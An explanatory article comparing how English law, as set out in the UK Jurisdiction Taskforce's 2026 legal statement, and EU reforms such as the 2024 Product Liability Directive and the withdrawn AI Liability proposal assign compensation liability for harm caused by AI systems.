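# Liability for harm caused by AI: the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce statement and the EU reforms compared

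## What the UK statement and the EU reforms are

Liability for harm caused by AI is the part of private law that decides who, if anyone, must compensate a person whom an AI system has injured or caused to lose money. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges and lawyers, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms (the legal statement), which explains how existing English law handles such claims. The European Union (EU) instead wrote new law, a 2024 Directive on defective products that covers software, including AI. The EU also planned a companion directive on fault, the AI Liability proposal, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

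An AI system has no legal personality in English law, so nobody can sue it. A claimant has to sue a person or company behind the system, and there may be several. A foundation model developer builds a general-purpose AI model. An application developer makes a product for a particular use, often on top of someone else's model, and a deployer uses that product in its own activities. Others supply data and hosting. No single participant sees the whole chain, as the law firm Enyo Law points out in *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), and the harm may have originated with any of them.

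### Contract, negligence and strict liability

Suppose a woman pays a private clinic for a scan. The clinic's scanner has built-in AI that marks suspected tumours for the radiologist who reads the images. The AI misses a tumour, the radiologist trusts the AI, and the cancer has spread by the time another doctor finds it. She could seek compensation in three ways.

Her contract is with the clinic. A contract for professional services usually includes a promise, written or implied, to use reasonable care and skill, and she can claim against the clinic if it broke that promise. The clinic has its own contract with the scanner's manufacturer, which may contain a warranty that the AI will find, say, 95 per cent of tumours above a certain size. According to the summary of the consultation draft in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*,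 a supplier whose AI falls short of a promised level of accuracy is in breach, however careful the supplier was. The clinic could then recover some or all of its loss from the manufacturer. Contracts can also cap or exclude liability, within limits. For example, an English business cannot use a contract term to escape liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. The Taskforce expects contract to settle most disputes between companies in an AI supply chain. Contract is much less useful to people outside the chain, because in general only the parties to a contract can enforce it.

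The patient has no contract with the manufacturer or with whoever trained the model, so to claim against them she needs negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care where the law requires it. (She would have had no contract with the hospital either if the National Health Service had treated her.) She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell below the required standard, that this caused her harm, and that harm of that kind was foreseeable. A doctor plainly owes a patient a duty of care, so the argument about the radiologist would depend on whether a competent colleague would have relied on the AI without looking harder at the image, and on whether earlier treatment would have helped. The argument about the manufacturer would be about testing, safeguards and monitoring. *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments*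 (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, uses a patient in a similar position to show where negligence takes over from contract.

If the AI causes harm even though everyone was careful, a negligence claim fails and the patient bears the loss unless a contract provides otherwise. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce as saying that "the risk of harm lies where it falls" in such cases.

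Strict liability is the main exception, because it does not depend on proof of fault. The patient would have to prove that the scanner was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her damage. Proof could still be hard. One missed tumour would probably not establish a defect, since nobody is entitled to expect a scanner to find every tumour.

In the UK this route comes from Part I of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 (the 1987 Act), which makes producers strictly liable for death, personal injury and damage to private property. The clinic could not use it to recover lost income. The example also depends on the AI being inside a machine, because in the Taskforce's view the 1987 Act probably does not cover the same AI bought as pure software, by download or as an online service.

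### The Taskforce and its statement

The Taskforce is part of LawtechUK, an initiative that the Ministry of Justice supports. Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls is the head of civil justice in England and Wales, and its members include two other senior judges. Its job, according to Fountain Court Chambers in *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), is to promote the use of English law and the UK's jurisdictions for technology and digital innovation. Vos (2025) said in his *Speech by the Master of the Rolls to the LawTech UK Conference* that legal services contributed £37 billion to the UK economy in the previous year. Companies around the world choose English law for their contracts partly because they think it predictable. The Taskforce therefore has some reason to conclude that English law can deal with a new technology,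 which is relevant when judging its favourable conclusion.

Vos gave three reasons for a statement on AI. First, similar projects were under way in the EU and the United States. Second, people in the UK were calling for legislation to create new liabilities, and the government would need a reliable account of existing law to judge those calls. Third, and he thought this was perhaps the strongest reason, there was uncertainty in the market about when developers and users of AI tools might have to pay if things went wrong.

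The Taskforce set up a subcommittee on AI liability in December 2024. Matthew Lavy KC, who had also worked on the Taskforce's first statement, led a drafting team of six barristers, advised by a wider group of academics and practitioners. One of the advisers, the solicitor Tom Whittaker, describes the result in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. The consultation on a draft ran from 14 January to 13 February 2026, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, and the Taskforce published the final statement, of about 130 pages, on 7 July. The main positions hardly changed between the two versions. Mishcon de Reya's comparison of them, *AI and liability* (2026), lists some additions, including passages on duties that a hospital or employer cannot hand to someone else and on claimants who are partly to blame for their own loss.

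The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that it can generate outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. The relationship between input and output is also unpredictable, the reasoning connecting them is opaque, and the user has only limited control over the output. The definition does not mention machine learning or language models. It covers both chatbots and self-driving cars, but presumably not a program that applies a fixed formula, however complicated.

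The drafters chose autonomy because they thought it was the source of the legal doubt. English private law has never had to deal with autonomy in anything but a human being, a point that *AI & liability* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) takes up from the consultation draft. A court can ask who designed or fitted a faulty brake, but it is less obvious whose conduct the court should examine when a system has arrived at its own way of doing a task. The Taskforce nevertheless thinks that true novelty is rare, and that in many cases a court can treat the AI as a tool of whoever controls it.

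The statement mainly concerns non-deliberate harm. The Society for Computers and Law (SCL) article *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that English law already has remedies against people who set out to injure or defraud others, and that using AI to do so seldom changes the analysis. Harm counts as non-deliberate if the person facing the claim did not intend it, so the statement still covers a developer who meant no harm but whose model a criminal misused. The limit is not strict, since the statement also deals with deceit, which requires a person to make a false statement knowingly or recklessly.

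Whittaker lists several subjects that the statement does not cover: the economic torts (wrongs such as persuading someone to break a contract), competition claims, intellectual property, data protection, the use of AI by public authorities, and the legal issues that arise when AI takes part in forming a contract. So the statement does not address an author's objection to the use of her books as training data, or a government department's refusal of a benefit based on an algorithm. Although the Taskforce has "UK" in its name, the statement concerns the law of England and Wales, and Scotland has its own private law.

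### Why a non-binding statement can matter

The legal statement is not binding. English courts are bound by legislation and the decisions of higher courts, so a judge can choose whether to follow the Taskforce's analysis, much as with a good textbook. The statement carries weight because it is a long specialist analysis and judges have little else to rely on. Few cases about AI harm have reached the courts, and the Law Gazette reported that the Taskforce found no sign that any court had yet applied the law of negligence to a failure of AI.

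The Taskforce's first statement, of November 2019, addressed a similar doubt about whether cryptoassets such as bitcoin are property in English law. It concluded that they are. The doubt arose because bitcoin fits neither of the two kinds of personal property that English law traditionally recognised: things a person can physically possess, and rights a person can enforce in court, such as a debt.

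Within weeks the point came before the High Court. A hacker had locked a Canadian insurance company's computer systems and demanded a ransom, and the company's insurer paid 950,000 dollars in bitcoin. According to the case summary in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020), the insurer traced 96 of the 109.25 bitcoins to an address linked to the Bitfinex exchange and asked for a proprietary injunction to stop anyone moving them. Such an injunction protects property that a claimant says belongs to it, so the judge first had to decide whether bitcoin could be property. On 13 December 2019 Mr Justice Bryan held that it could. He adopted the Taskforce's analysis, calling it "compelling", in a passage quoted in SCL's *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020).

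The Taskforce's statement had helped to persuade a judge within a month, but his ruling was limited. He heard only the insurer's side and decided no more than a temporary order required. The High Court did not confirm after a full trial that a cryptocurrency can be property until 2024, in a case called D'Aloia. Parliament then settled the question with an Act that became law on 2 December 2025, six years after the statement. The Act followed recommendations of the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales and proposes reforms. The Law Commission says in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* that the Act removes uncertainty that remained because no higher court had given a definitive ruling.

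Courts may also find the statement on AI harder to adopt as a whole. Whether bitcoin can be property is a yes-or-no question. On AI, the Taskforce often concludes that liability will depend heavily on the facts, so a judge who agrees with the statement would still have to decide whether those facts make the defendant liable.

The statement also describes the law as it stands. "We deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be," Lavy told the Law Gazette. The original plan was a little wider, since Vos had said in March 2025 that the project would keep an eye on whether legislation was necessary. Lavy still came close to a view on policy in a comment that Legal IT Insider printed, saying that "providing remedies for AI harms does not require a new liability regime". But where existing law gives an injured person nothing, the Taskforce records the gap without proposing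 a way to fill it. The EU institutions, by contrast, were deciding what the law ought to be.

### The shared origin of the product liability rules

The UK and EU rules on strict liability for defective products both began with a directive that the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, adopted in 1985. A directive sets out what national law must achieve and leaves each member state to pass its own legislation. The UK, then a member, passed the 1987 Act to implement the directive.

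The UK left the EU on 31 January 2020 but continued to apply EU law during a transition period that lasted until the end of that year. The 1987 Act stayed in force as domestic legislation, but later EU reforms would no longer become part of the law of England and Wales.

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published two proposals. One was for a new product liability directive to replace that of 1985. The other, the AI Liability proposal, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The EU adopted the first on 23 October 2024 as Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the 2024 Directive, and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line. The 1985 rules continue to govern products put on the market before that date.

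The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the AI Liability proposal, and did so later that year. When Vos spoke in March 2025, he still described it as work in progress and cited it as a reason for English law not to fall behind. The EU's better-known AI Act regulates how companies develop and use AI, but does not set out who must compensate whom. For claims that depend on fault, people in the EU therefore rely on the national law of each member state, much as people in England rely on negligence.

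## Liability for fault in English law and in the EU's withdrawn proposal

According to the Taskforce, a duty of care becomes harder to establish further up the supply chain, from the deployer to the companies that built the AI.

### Duty of care along the supply chain

The deployer is usually the easiest defendant, since using AI does not alter a radiologist's duty to the patient. The application developer's duty is less certain. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the company that made the scan-reading tool may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. A foundation model developer is unlikely to owe a duty when someone uses its model for a purpose that it could not foresee or, according to Bristows' account of the consultation draft in *Can AI be sued*, that companies further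 down the chain did not test enough.

Most of this follows from foreseeability. A company that sells tumour-detection software knows who will suffer if it fails, whereas a company that trained a general-purpose model may not know that someone has adapted it to read scans. The Taskforce's conclusion would presumably apply less strongly to a foundation model developer that advertised its model to hospitals for that purpose.

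An application developer can also take on a duty through its own conduct. If it has sent out updates to deal with risks, a court may be readier to find that it assumed responsibility for those risks. The Taskforce relies on Tulip Trading, a 2023 case in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that the developers of bitcoin software owed duties to an owner whose coins were allegedly stolen. It seems odd to increase a company's exposure because it repaired its product, but A&O Shearman answer that a developer that leaves a known fault alone is more likely to hurt someone and will look careless if a court finds a duty anyway.

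English law does not usually hold one person liable for what another chooses to do. An exception applies to someone who creates a "source of danger" that a third party then exploits. The Taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that a developer could fall within this exception if it releases a system without suitable safeguards, knowing that misuse could cause certain kinds of harm. It expects such cases to be rare, and the more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the facts would have to be. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some knives will be used in violent crime but is not liable for the stabbings.

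That comparison is open to doubt. A&O Shearman point out that misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage than misuse of a knife. They also cite Begum v Maran (2021), in which the Court of Appeal allowed a claim to continue against a company that had sold a ship for scrap, knowing that it would probably go to a dangerous breaking yard in Bangladesh. The court decided only that the claim was arguable, and English judges remain reluctant to recognise duties to an unlimited class of people. Unlike a knife manufacturer, which loses control of its product at the point of sale, a company that runs its model as an online service can often watch for misuse and cut off a customer. The Taskforce allows for this, and Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes it as saying that liability may arise where someone had the power to prevent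 misuse and should have used it.

### The hospital example

The final statement added another way for hospital patients to claim. Hospitals owe their patients a non-delegable duty, which means that a hospital can pay someone else to do the work but remains responsible for how they do it.

Suppose an NHS trust buys an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer. The trust tests the tool and trains its staff properly, but a software fault causes the tool to miss a patient's tumour. An ordinary negligence claim against the trust would fail because the trust was careful. In the Taskforce's view, the trust may still be liable, and it cannot defend itself by blaming the developer.

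Liability probably still requires someone to have been careless. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) traces the rule to Woodland v Essex County Council, a 2013 Supreme Court case about whether an education authority was liable for a contractor's negligence after a schoolgirl suffered a brain injury in a swimming lesson the contractor ran. On that reasoning, the trust would be liable for a developer's negligence, but not for an error that no reasonable developer could have prevented.

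Davie v New Merton Board Mills (1959) may also cause difficulty. In that case, the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that an employer was not liable for a hidden defect in a tool from a reputable supplier, even though the manufacturer had been negligent. Parliament reversed that result for employees in 1969, but not for patients. A court would have to decide whether diagnostic software is more like the tool or the swimming teacher, who performs part of the organisation's own task.

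If the trust has to pay, it can seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which allows a person liable for damage to recover a fair share from anyone else liable for the same damage. The trust would have to show that the patient could have sued the developer, which normally means proving that the developer owed the patient a duty, was careless and caused the harm. The trust would therefore have to argue about how the software went wrong, which the patient did not have to do. If damages were £500,000 and the judge put 80 per cent of the responsibility on the developer, the trust would recover £400,000, though a liability cap in its contract with the developer might reduce that sum.

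### The standard of care

A defendant who owes a duty must do what a reasonable person in its position would have done. Courts judge a professional by whether a responsible body of the same profession would have acted in that way. The Taskforce expects courts to look at industry guidance, expert evidence, the choice of model and how the defendant tested it.

Using a new system from an untested provider without proper checks is likely to be a breach, and so is failing to oversee its output. Professionals should understand the tools they use, and may be in breach if they hide that use from clients or put confidential information into a system that does not protect it.

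A professional may also be negligent for not using AI. The Taskforce's example is a radiologist who does not use a system that is extremely effective at finding tumours. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, which represents lawyers acting for injured people, thought this too simple. Its response to the draft, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), argues that failing to use cutting-edge technology is unlikely to be negligent, because a tool becomes part of the required standard only once large studies support it and clinical guidelines or the medical royal colleges recommend it. This seems right, and it means the standard will usually lag some way behind what the best systems can do.

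A court can reduce an injured person's damages if she was partly at fault, for example by ignoring warnings or failing to step in when errors first appeared. The Taskforce thinks this is more likely when she was using the AI commercially. A hospital patient who never used the software would be unlikely to have her damages reduced.

### Proving causation

The basic test of causation is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's breach. The claimant must prove on the balance of probabilities (that is, as more likely than not) that it would not have happened.

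For the patient with the missed tumour, this involves two questions. The first is the medical question of whether earlier treatment would have changed the outcome, which can defeat a claim even when no AI is involved. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a cancer diagnosis and cut the patient's chance of long-term survival from 42 to 25 per cent. His claim failed because he would probably not have survived that long even with a prompt diagnosis. The second question is whether the tool would have flagged the tumour if the developer had taken proper care. If the developer trained it on too few scans of older patients, for example, nobody can read through the neural network and find where that omission led to this error. The developer may also have since replaced the model or deleted its records.

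The Taskforce says that if the gap exists because the defendant failed to keep records, the court can draw inferences against the defendant or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. The Court of Appeal did something similar in a 2010 case about a ship worker's hearing loss, where the employer had not measured the noise. The Taskforce also says experts can run simulations, for example by putting the patient's scan through the original model and a version trained on better data, then comparing the results. If the better version usually finds the tumour and the original usually misses it, the claimant has good evidence. But she needs access to the model and money for the experiment.

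The Taskforce points to Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002) for cases where proof is impossible in principle. Several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Medical science could not show whose asbestos had caused the disease, so every employer would have escaped liability under the "but for" test. The House of Lords held that it was enough that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk.

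Fairchild may not help many AI claimants. Courts have not applied it outside personal injury, though the Taskforce notes that some argue they should. The Fairchild claimants could also show that asbestos had caused the disease and that their employers had wrongly exposed them to it, but a patient harmed by AI may be unable to show that anyone's carelessness played a part. Her case could be closer to Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority (1988), in which a premature baby lost his sight and a hospital's negligent use of oxygen was one of five possible causes. The House of Lords refused to assume that the negligence was the cause.

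The final statement adds a separate principle, material contribution to damage, which applies when several wrongdoers contribute to one harm but none of their breaches was necessary or sufficient to cause it. In the Taskforce's example, which Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe, two waste plants, one run by human employees and the other by an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. Mishcon de Reya report that courts have mostly used the principle in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, but that the Supreme Court recently endorsed it more generally. The principle could help where a poor model and a careless deployer both contributed to an accident, but it does not help a claimant who cannot show that a particular defendant contributed.

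Legal causation also depends on whether a later event breaks the chain between the breach and the harm, as a criminal's deliberate misuse often does. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers feared that courts might decide that an AI system's learning of new behaviour also breaks the chain, leaving nobody liable. In its final statement, however, the Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for a system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would still depend on the system's capabilities and how closely people supervised it, or should have. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce also accepts that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous agents without developing the law further.

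The draft said that courts "may well" approach factual causation differently where evidence is difficult, but that whether they would do so for AI "remains to be seen". The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' main objection was that a law firm would be taking a very large risk with such a case, so an injured person might not find a lawyer at all. The final text discusses causation at greater length, which gives claimants' lawyers more arguments but no way to predict whether they will succeed.

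At the launch, Lavy, the lead drafter, addressed the consultation's questions about liability gaps. The Law Gazette paraphrased him as saying that the causation gap was more theoretical than real, since courts had found ways to resolve difficult cases such as the mesothelioma claims. He also accepted that certainty might have to wait for decided cases. His answer concerns what a judge could do once a case reaches trial, whereas the association was worried about cases that never reach trial. If both are right, there could be no decisions for some time, because test cases need someone willing to fund them.

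### The parliamentary committees

Two committees at Westminster have since criticised how the law divides responsibility. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, said in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who often have less power and fewer resources and are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee also found that gaps between regulators leave some people without redress. It called for an AI Bill and a new regulator, and its recommendations would place duties of due diligence on developers as well as deployers, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*.

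The Taskforce's account of the law gives the committee some support. Clyde & Co describe how a foundation model developer may use its contract to exclude liability for a customer's deployment and leave the customer to do the testing. A company in the middle of the supply chain may then be unable to pass its losses on to its suppliers, or to its own customers if they are powerful. A patient never agreed to the contract, so she keeps her right to sue the developer in negligence, but that right may be of little use for the reasons already given about duty.

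In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed inadequate liability and redress among ten "critical gaps" in the UK's framework for AI safety. The MPs on the committee suggested that a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm may be necessary, along with four other approaches, including a framework of digital rights with remedies. English courts award damages for breach of a statutory duty only if Parliament intended to give individuals that right, so Parliament would need to specify whether an injured person could sue or only a regulator could act.

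### The AI Liability proposal

The AI Liability proposal of 2022 was narrower: it dealt only with proof and left each member state to define fault and damage in its own law. It applied to claims outside contract, and its two main provisions were Articles 3 and 4.

Article 3 dealt with evidence about high-risk AI systems, a category taken from the AI Act that includes many medical devices. A person who suspected that such a system had harmed her could ask its provider (broadly, the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name) or its user (the deployer) for relevant evidence. If they refused, a court could order disclosure if she presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The order had to be necessary and proportionate and take account of trade secrets. If a defendant in a damages claim disobeyed, the court would presume the breach of duty of care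 that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could try to rebut this. English courts already have wide powers to order disclosure, sometimes before a claim begins, so Article 3 would have made more difference in countries where judges rarely order a party to hand over internal documents.

Article 4 created a rebuttable presumption about causation. It would have linked the defendant's fault to what the AI did or failed to do, on three conditions:

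- The claimant proved the defendant's fault, or the court presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
- It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the AI's output, or its failure to produce one.
- The claimant proved that this output or failure gave rise to the damage.

A provider of a high-risk system was at fault only if it breached certain AI Act requirements, such as those on training data, human oversight and accuracy. A professional user was at fault if, for instance, it ignored the instructions or fed the system irrelevant data.

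For high-risk AI systems, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For other systems, it applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. It applied to someone using AI privately only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so.

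If the hospital were in an EU country and a radiologist considered the AI's advice before making the decision, the patient would probably have gained nothing from the proposal. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, exclude harm that follows from a human assessment where the AI only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such harm can be traced to a person in the ordinary way. Many of the diagnostic tools in the Taskforce's examples only advise a person, who then makes the decision.

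Suppose instead that the tool clears scans without a doctor reviewing them. The developer refuses the patient's request for its training and test records, and a court orders disclosure. The records show that the training data included too few older patients, in breach of the AI Act. She is 78, so it is reasonably likely that the breach influenced the result. The court would then presume that the poor data caused the tool to miss her tumour, unless the developer proved otherwise, perhaps by showing that a properly trained version misses it too. She would still have to prove that the missed tumour led to her injury, including that earlier treatment would have helped. Article 4 would not have helped her against a hospital that had followed the tool's instructions.

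The proposal therefore dealt with the part of causation that opacity makes hardest to prove, and would have given the patient's lawyer a rule to rely on from the start. It did little to address the developers of foundation models. If another company had built the diagnostic tool on a foundation model, that company would normally be the provider of the high-risk system, and Article 3 would not apply to the model's developer.

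### The withdrawal

In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement" between the EU's legislators. It said it would assess whether to table another proposal or take a different approach. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later argued that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, because member states would have implemented it differently. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

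Supporters of withdrawal, including industry groups, thought it too early to add more rules while companies were still adapting to the AI Act and the 2024 Directive. That directive has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions, which would already help many people with physical injuries. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected that withdrawal would leave companies and claimants facing different national laws and would mainly benefit large technology companies. The 2024 Directive does not allow claims against a deployer that is not itself responsible for the product. Nor does it cover discrimination, so a job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment system could not use it to claim for that discrimination.

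Virkkunen's point about uniformity has some merit, since the proposal left fault to national law. But it also supports a stronger measure, such as the one the law professor Philipp Hacker had recommended in a September 2024 study for the European Parliament's research service. He proposed turning the directive into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and extending it to general-purpose AI and other software.

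The national laws that govern these claims differ widely, so the patient with the missed tumour could have a different claim in Germany than in France. German law generally requires the claimant to prove fault, though its courts have eased that burden in claims against manufacturers. French law can make whoever controls a thing liable for the damage it causes without proof of fault, but lawyers disagree about whether software counts as a thing.

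## Whether software counts as a product

A patient can claim under the 1987 Act only if the thing that harmed her was a product. Whether AI counts as a product may depend on how the supplier delivered it.

### The wording of the 1987 Act

Section 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including a product that forms part of another. Section 45, quoted in Legal 500's guide, defines goods to include substances, growing crops, things attached to land, and any ship, aircraft or vehicle. Neither section mentions software. Everything listed is physical, but the word "include" leaves room for other things.

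Lawyers generally agree that software counts as a product when it is part of a physical product, such as the AI built into a clinic's scanner. If the clinic instead sends its images to an online service that runs the same AI, there may be no product, because the Taskforce thinks pure software is unlikely to be "goods". An injured patient would then have to prove negligence. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the Taskforce's final statement treats strict liability as unlikely to apply to most AI tools that professionals use.

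This view may also protect a developer whose software is built into a machine. A component counts as a product under the 1987 Act only if it is goods or electricity. The company that made a faulty bracket for the scanner would therefore be strictly liable, but a company that sent the scanner's manufacturer a faulty AI program by download probably would not. The patient could still sue the scanner's manufacturer.

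The wording of legislation gives the Taskforce's view some support. Parliament named electricity separately from goods, which suggests that it did not expect "goods" to cover intangible things. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 also defines goods as tangible items and sets out separate rights for "digital content".

The Taskforce thought it "unlikely" that software counts as a product, but a judge could disagree. Section 1 requires courts to interpret this part of the 1987 Act in line with the 1985 directive, which defined a product as "all movables". In 1988 the European Commission told a member of the European Parliament that this included software. The Commission's opinion did not bind any court, but a claimant could use it to argue that "goods" should have a wide meaning.

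### The English cases on software

English judges have mostly considered the question in commercial disputes. In St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd (1996), the council had bought software to help set the community charge, a local tax on adults. The program overstated the population, so the council set the charge too low and lost money. The Court of Appeal held that the supplier, ICL, had broken its contract.

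One of the judges, Sir Iain Glidewell, also considered whether the program was goods under the legislation on sale and supply. He thought a disk carrying a program was goods, and a fault in the program made the disk defective. He compared the disk to a car repair manual with wrong instructions, which would be defective even if it was well printed. But he thought a program without a disk was not goods, so the council had received no goods, because ICL's employee had installed the program and taken the disk away.

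On that reasoning, a developer would supply goods if it posted a diagnostic tool to a clinic on a memory stick, but not if the clinic downloaded the same tool. It is hard to see why a patient's rights should depend on how the tool was delivered. But Sir Iain's remarks do not bind later courts, because ICL had broken its contract whether or not the program was goods. They also concerned a buyer's rights against its supplier, whereas the 1987 Act protects people who may have bought nothing.

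Computer Associates v Software Incubator was about a sales agent's claim for compensation. Software Incubator had promoted Computer Associates' software, which customers received electronically, until Computer Associates ended the arrangement. The regulations on commercial agents, which implemented another EU directive, protected only agents who dealt in goods. The Court of Appeal held in 2018 that software supplied without a physical medium was not goods. The Supreme Court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice before the UK left the EU.

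The Court of Justice ruled in September 2021 that supplying software for a fee with a perpetual licence could be a sale of goods. It held that goods are things that have a monetary value and that people can trade, and that software meets this description. The supply was a sale because the customer could use the software indefinitely, much like an owner.

A claimant could cite the ruling as evidence that "goods" need not be tangible, but it does not decide what the word means in the 1987 Act. The court was interpreting a directive meant to protect agents, and an agent who sells software does much the same work whether or not the software comes on a disk. Perpetual licences were also important to the court's reasoning, but many companies now sell access to AI by monthly subscription or charge for each use.

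### Software in the 2024 Directive

Article 4 of the 2024 Directive removes this doubt for the EU. It defines a product as any movable thing and expressly includes software. The recitals give operating systems, apps and AI systems as examples, and make clear that a program is a product however it is supplied, whether the user installs it on a computer or reaches it through the cloud. The law firm Weightmans notes in *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* that the definition also extends to updates.

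A patient in the EU could therefore treat both the scanner and the online service as products. The recitals mention AI systems but not the models inside them. However, the directive also covers intangible components, so if an application developer built a diagnostic tool on a foundation model, the model would probably count as a component.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Open-source software is software whose code anyone may use, change and pass on. If a volunteer publishes an image-recognition program on a public website, a patient cannot claim against the volunteer under the directive. If a company builds that program into a scanner and sells it, the company, not the volunteer, is responsible for defects in the program.

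Software that costs nothing can still be commercial. The recitals treat a supplier as acting commercially if it asks for personal data in return and uses the data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A free chatbot that collects its users' conversations for advertising would fall within the directive. The position is less clear when a company gives away an AI model to attract customers to its paid services. The model might not qualify as open-source if its licence restricts how people may use it. If it did qualify, a court would have to decide whether the free release was part of the company's commercial activity, and the directive gives no detailed test for this.

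### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Information is not a product under the 2024 Directive. The recitals give the content of media files and e-books as examples, along with the mere source code of software. The Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in June 2021 in VI v Krone, a case about the 1985 directive.

An Austrian newspaper printed a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. It told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. One reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher for €4,400. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and had nothing to do with the newspaper as a physical object. Sir Iain's car manual would presumably not be a defective product either, even though its buyer could complain to the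 shop. This is a good reason not to apply his reasoning about sales to the 1987 Act.

If the reader had instead asked a chatbot, and it had told her to leave the horseradish on for three hours, the developer could argue that she was hurt by information, as in the real case, and that she chose to follow it. It would be strange if a newspaper escaped strict liability for a mistaken column but a chatbot's developer was strictly liable for repeating it word for word.

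Her lawyer would answer that a chatbot's purpose is to produce answers, whereas the horseradish advice was not a feature of the newspaper. A tendency to produce dangerous answers is therefore arguably a fault in the software. The 2024 Directive offers some support, because its recitals treat the supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a service that can form part of a product, even though traffic data is information. Diagnostic software also often produces only information. If the exclusion covered every output that a person reads and acts on, the directive would miss many of the AI systems it was supposed to cover.

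The lawyer's argument seems better where the software generated the advice, particularly if the developer promoted the software for health questions. It is weaker where a chatbot accurately quotes somebody else's mistake. The Court of Justice has not yet had to apply the directive to either situation.

American courts face a similar problem. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI to continue, but only where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. That distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but harder to apply to the horseradish answer, where the complaint about the design is that it led to the words.

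### The Law Commission's review

The Law Commission first reported on defective products in 1977, ten years before the 1987 Act. Its present review grew out of a 2021 consultation on what it should work on next. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, that consultation and separate ones by the government's product safety office showed support for reform. RPC's *Product liability and recall* records that the Law Commission announced the review on 30 July 2025 and began the main work in September.

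The Law Commission described the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose" in its terms of reference, *Product Liability*, published in December 2025. One of its questions was whether the definition of a product should include software that a customer downloads. The terms also make "promoting innovation and adoption" of new technology a consideration. Baker McKenzie (2026) think the EU's reform heavily influenced the terms, but see no guarantee that the UK will copy it.

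The consultation paper followed on 8 October 2026. On its project page, *Product liability*, the Law Commission provisionally proposes that "product" should cover software and AI systems, whether supplied in a physical object or digitally. It also proposes widening the meaning of "supply" to include downloads and other digital delivery, because the 1987 Act describes supply in terms of selling, hiring out, lending or giving away goods, which fits poorly with a customer who logs in to a system on someone else's computer. Other proposals concern proof, defendants, types of damage and time limits.

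The new definition would also include "the design components and features of social media and other online platforms". The 2024 Directive has no equivalent wording, but it may already cover a platform's app, since the app is software. The Law Commission presumably refers to design to separate features such as endless scrolling from the posts that users write.

The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Even then, the law will change only if Parliament acts. The Law Commission published its final report on digital assets in June 2023, and the resulting Act, which was very short, became law about two and a half years later. At the same pace, a new definition of a product would become law in 2030.

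The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which gives ministers power to make rules on product safety, defines a product more narrowly, as "a tangible item that results from a method of production". That Act does not deal with compensation, so it does not decide what "product" means in the 1987 Act. But if Parliament adopted the Law Commission's proposal without amending the 2025 Act, a chatbot would count as a product in an injured person's claim against its developer but not under the ministers' power to make safety rules.

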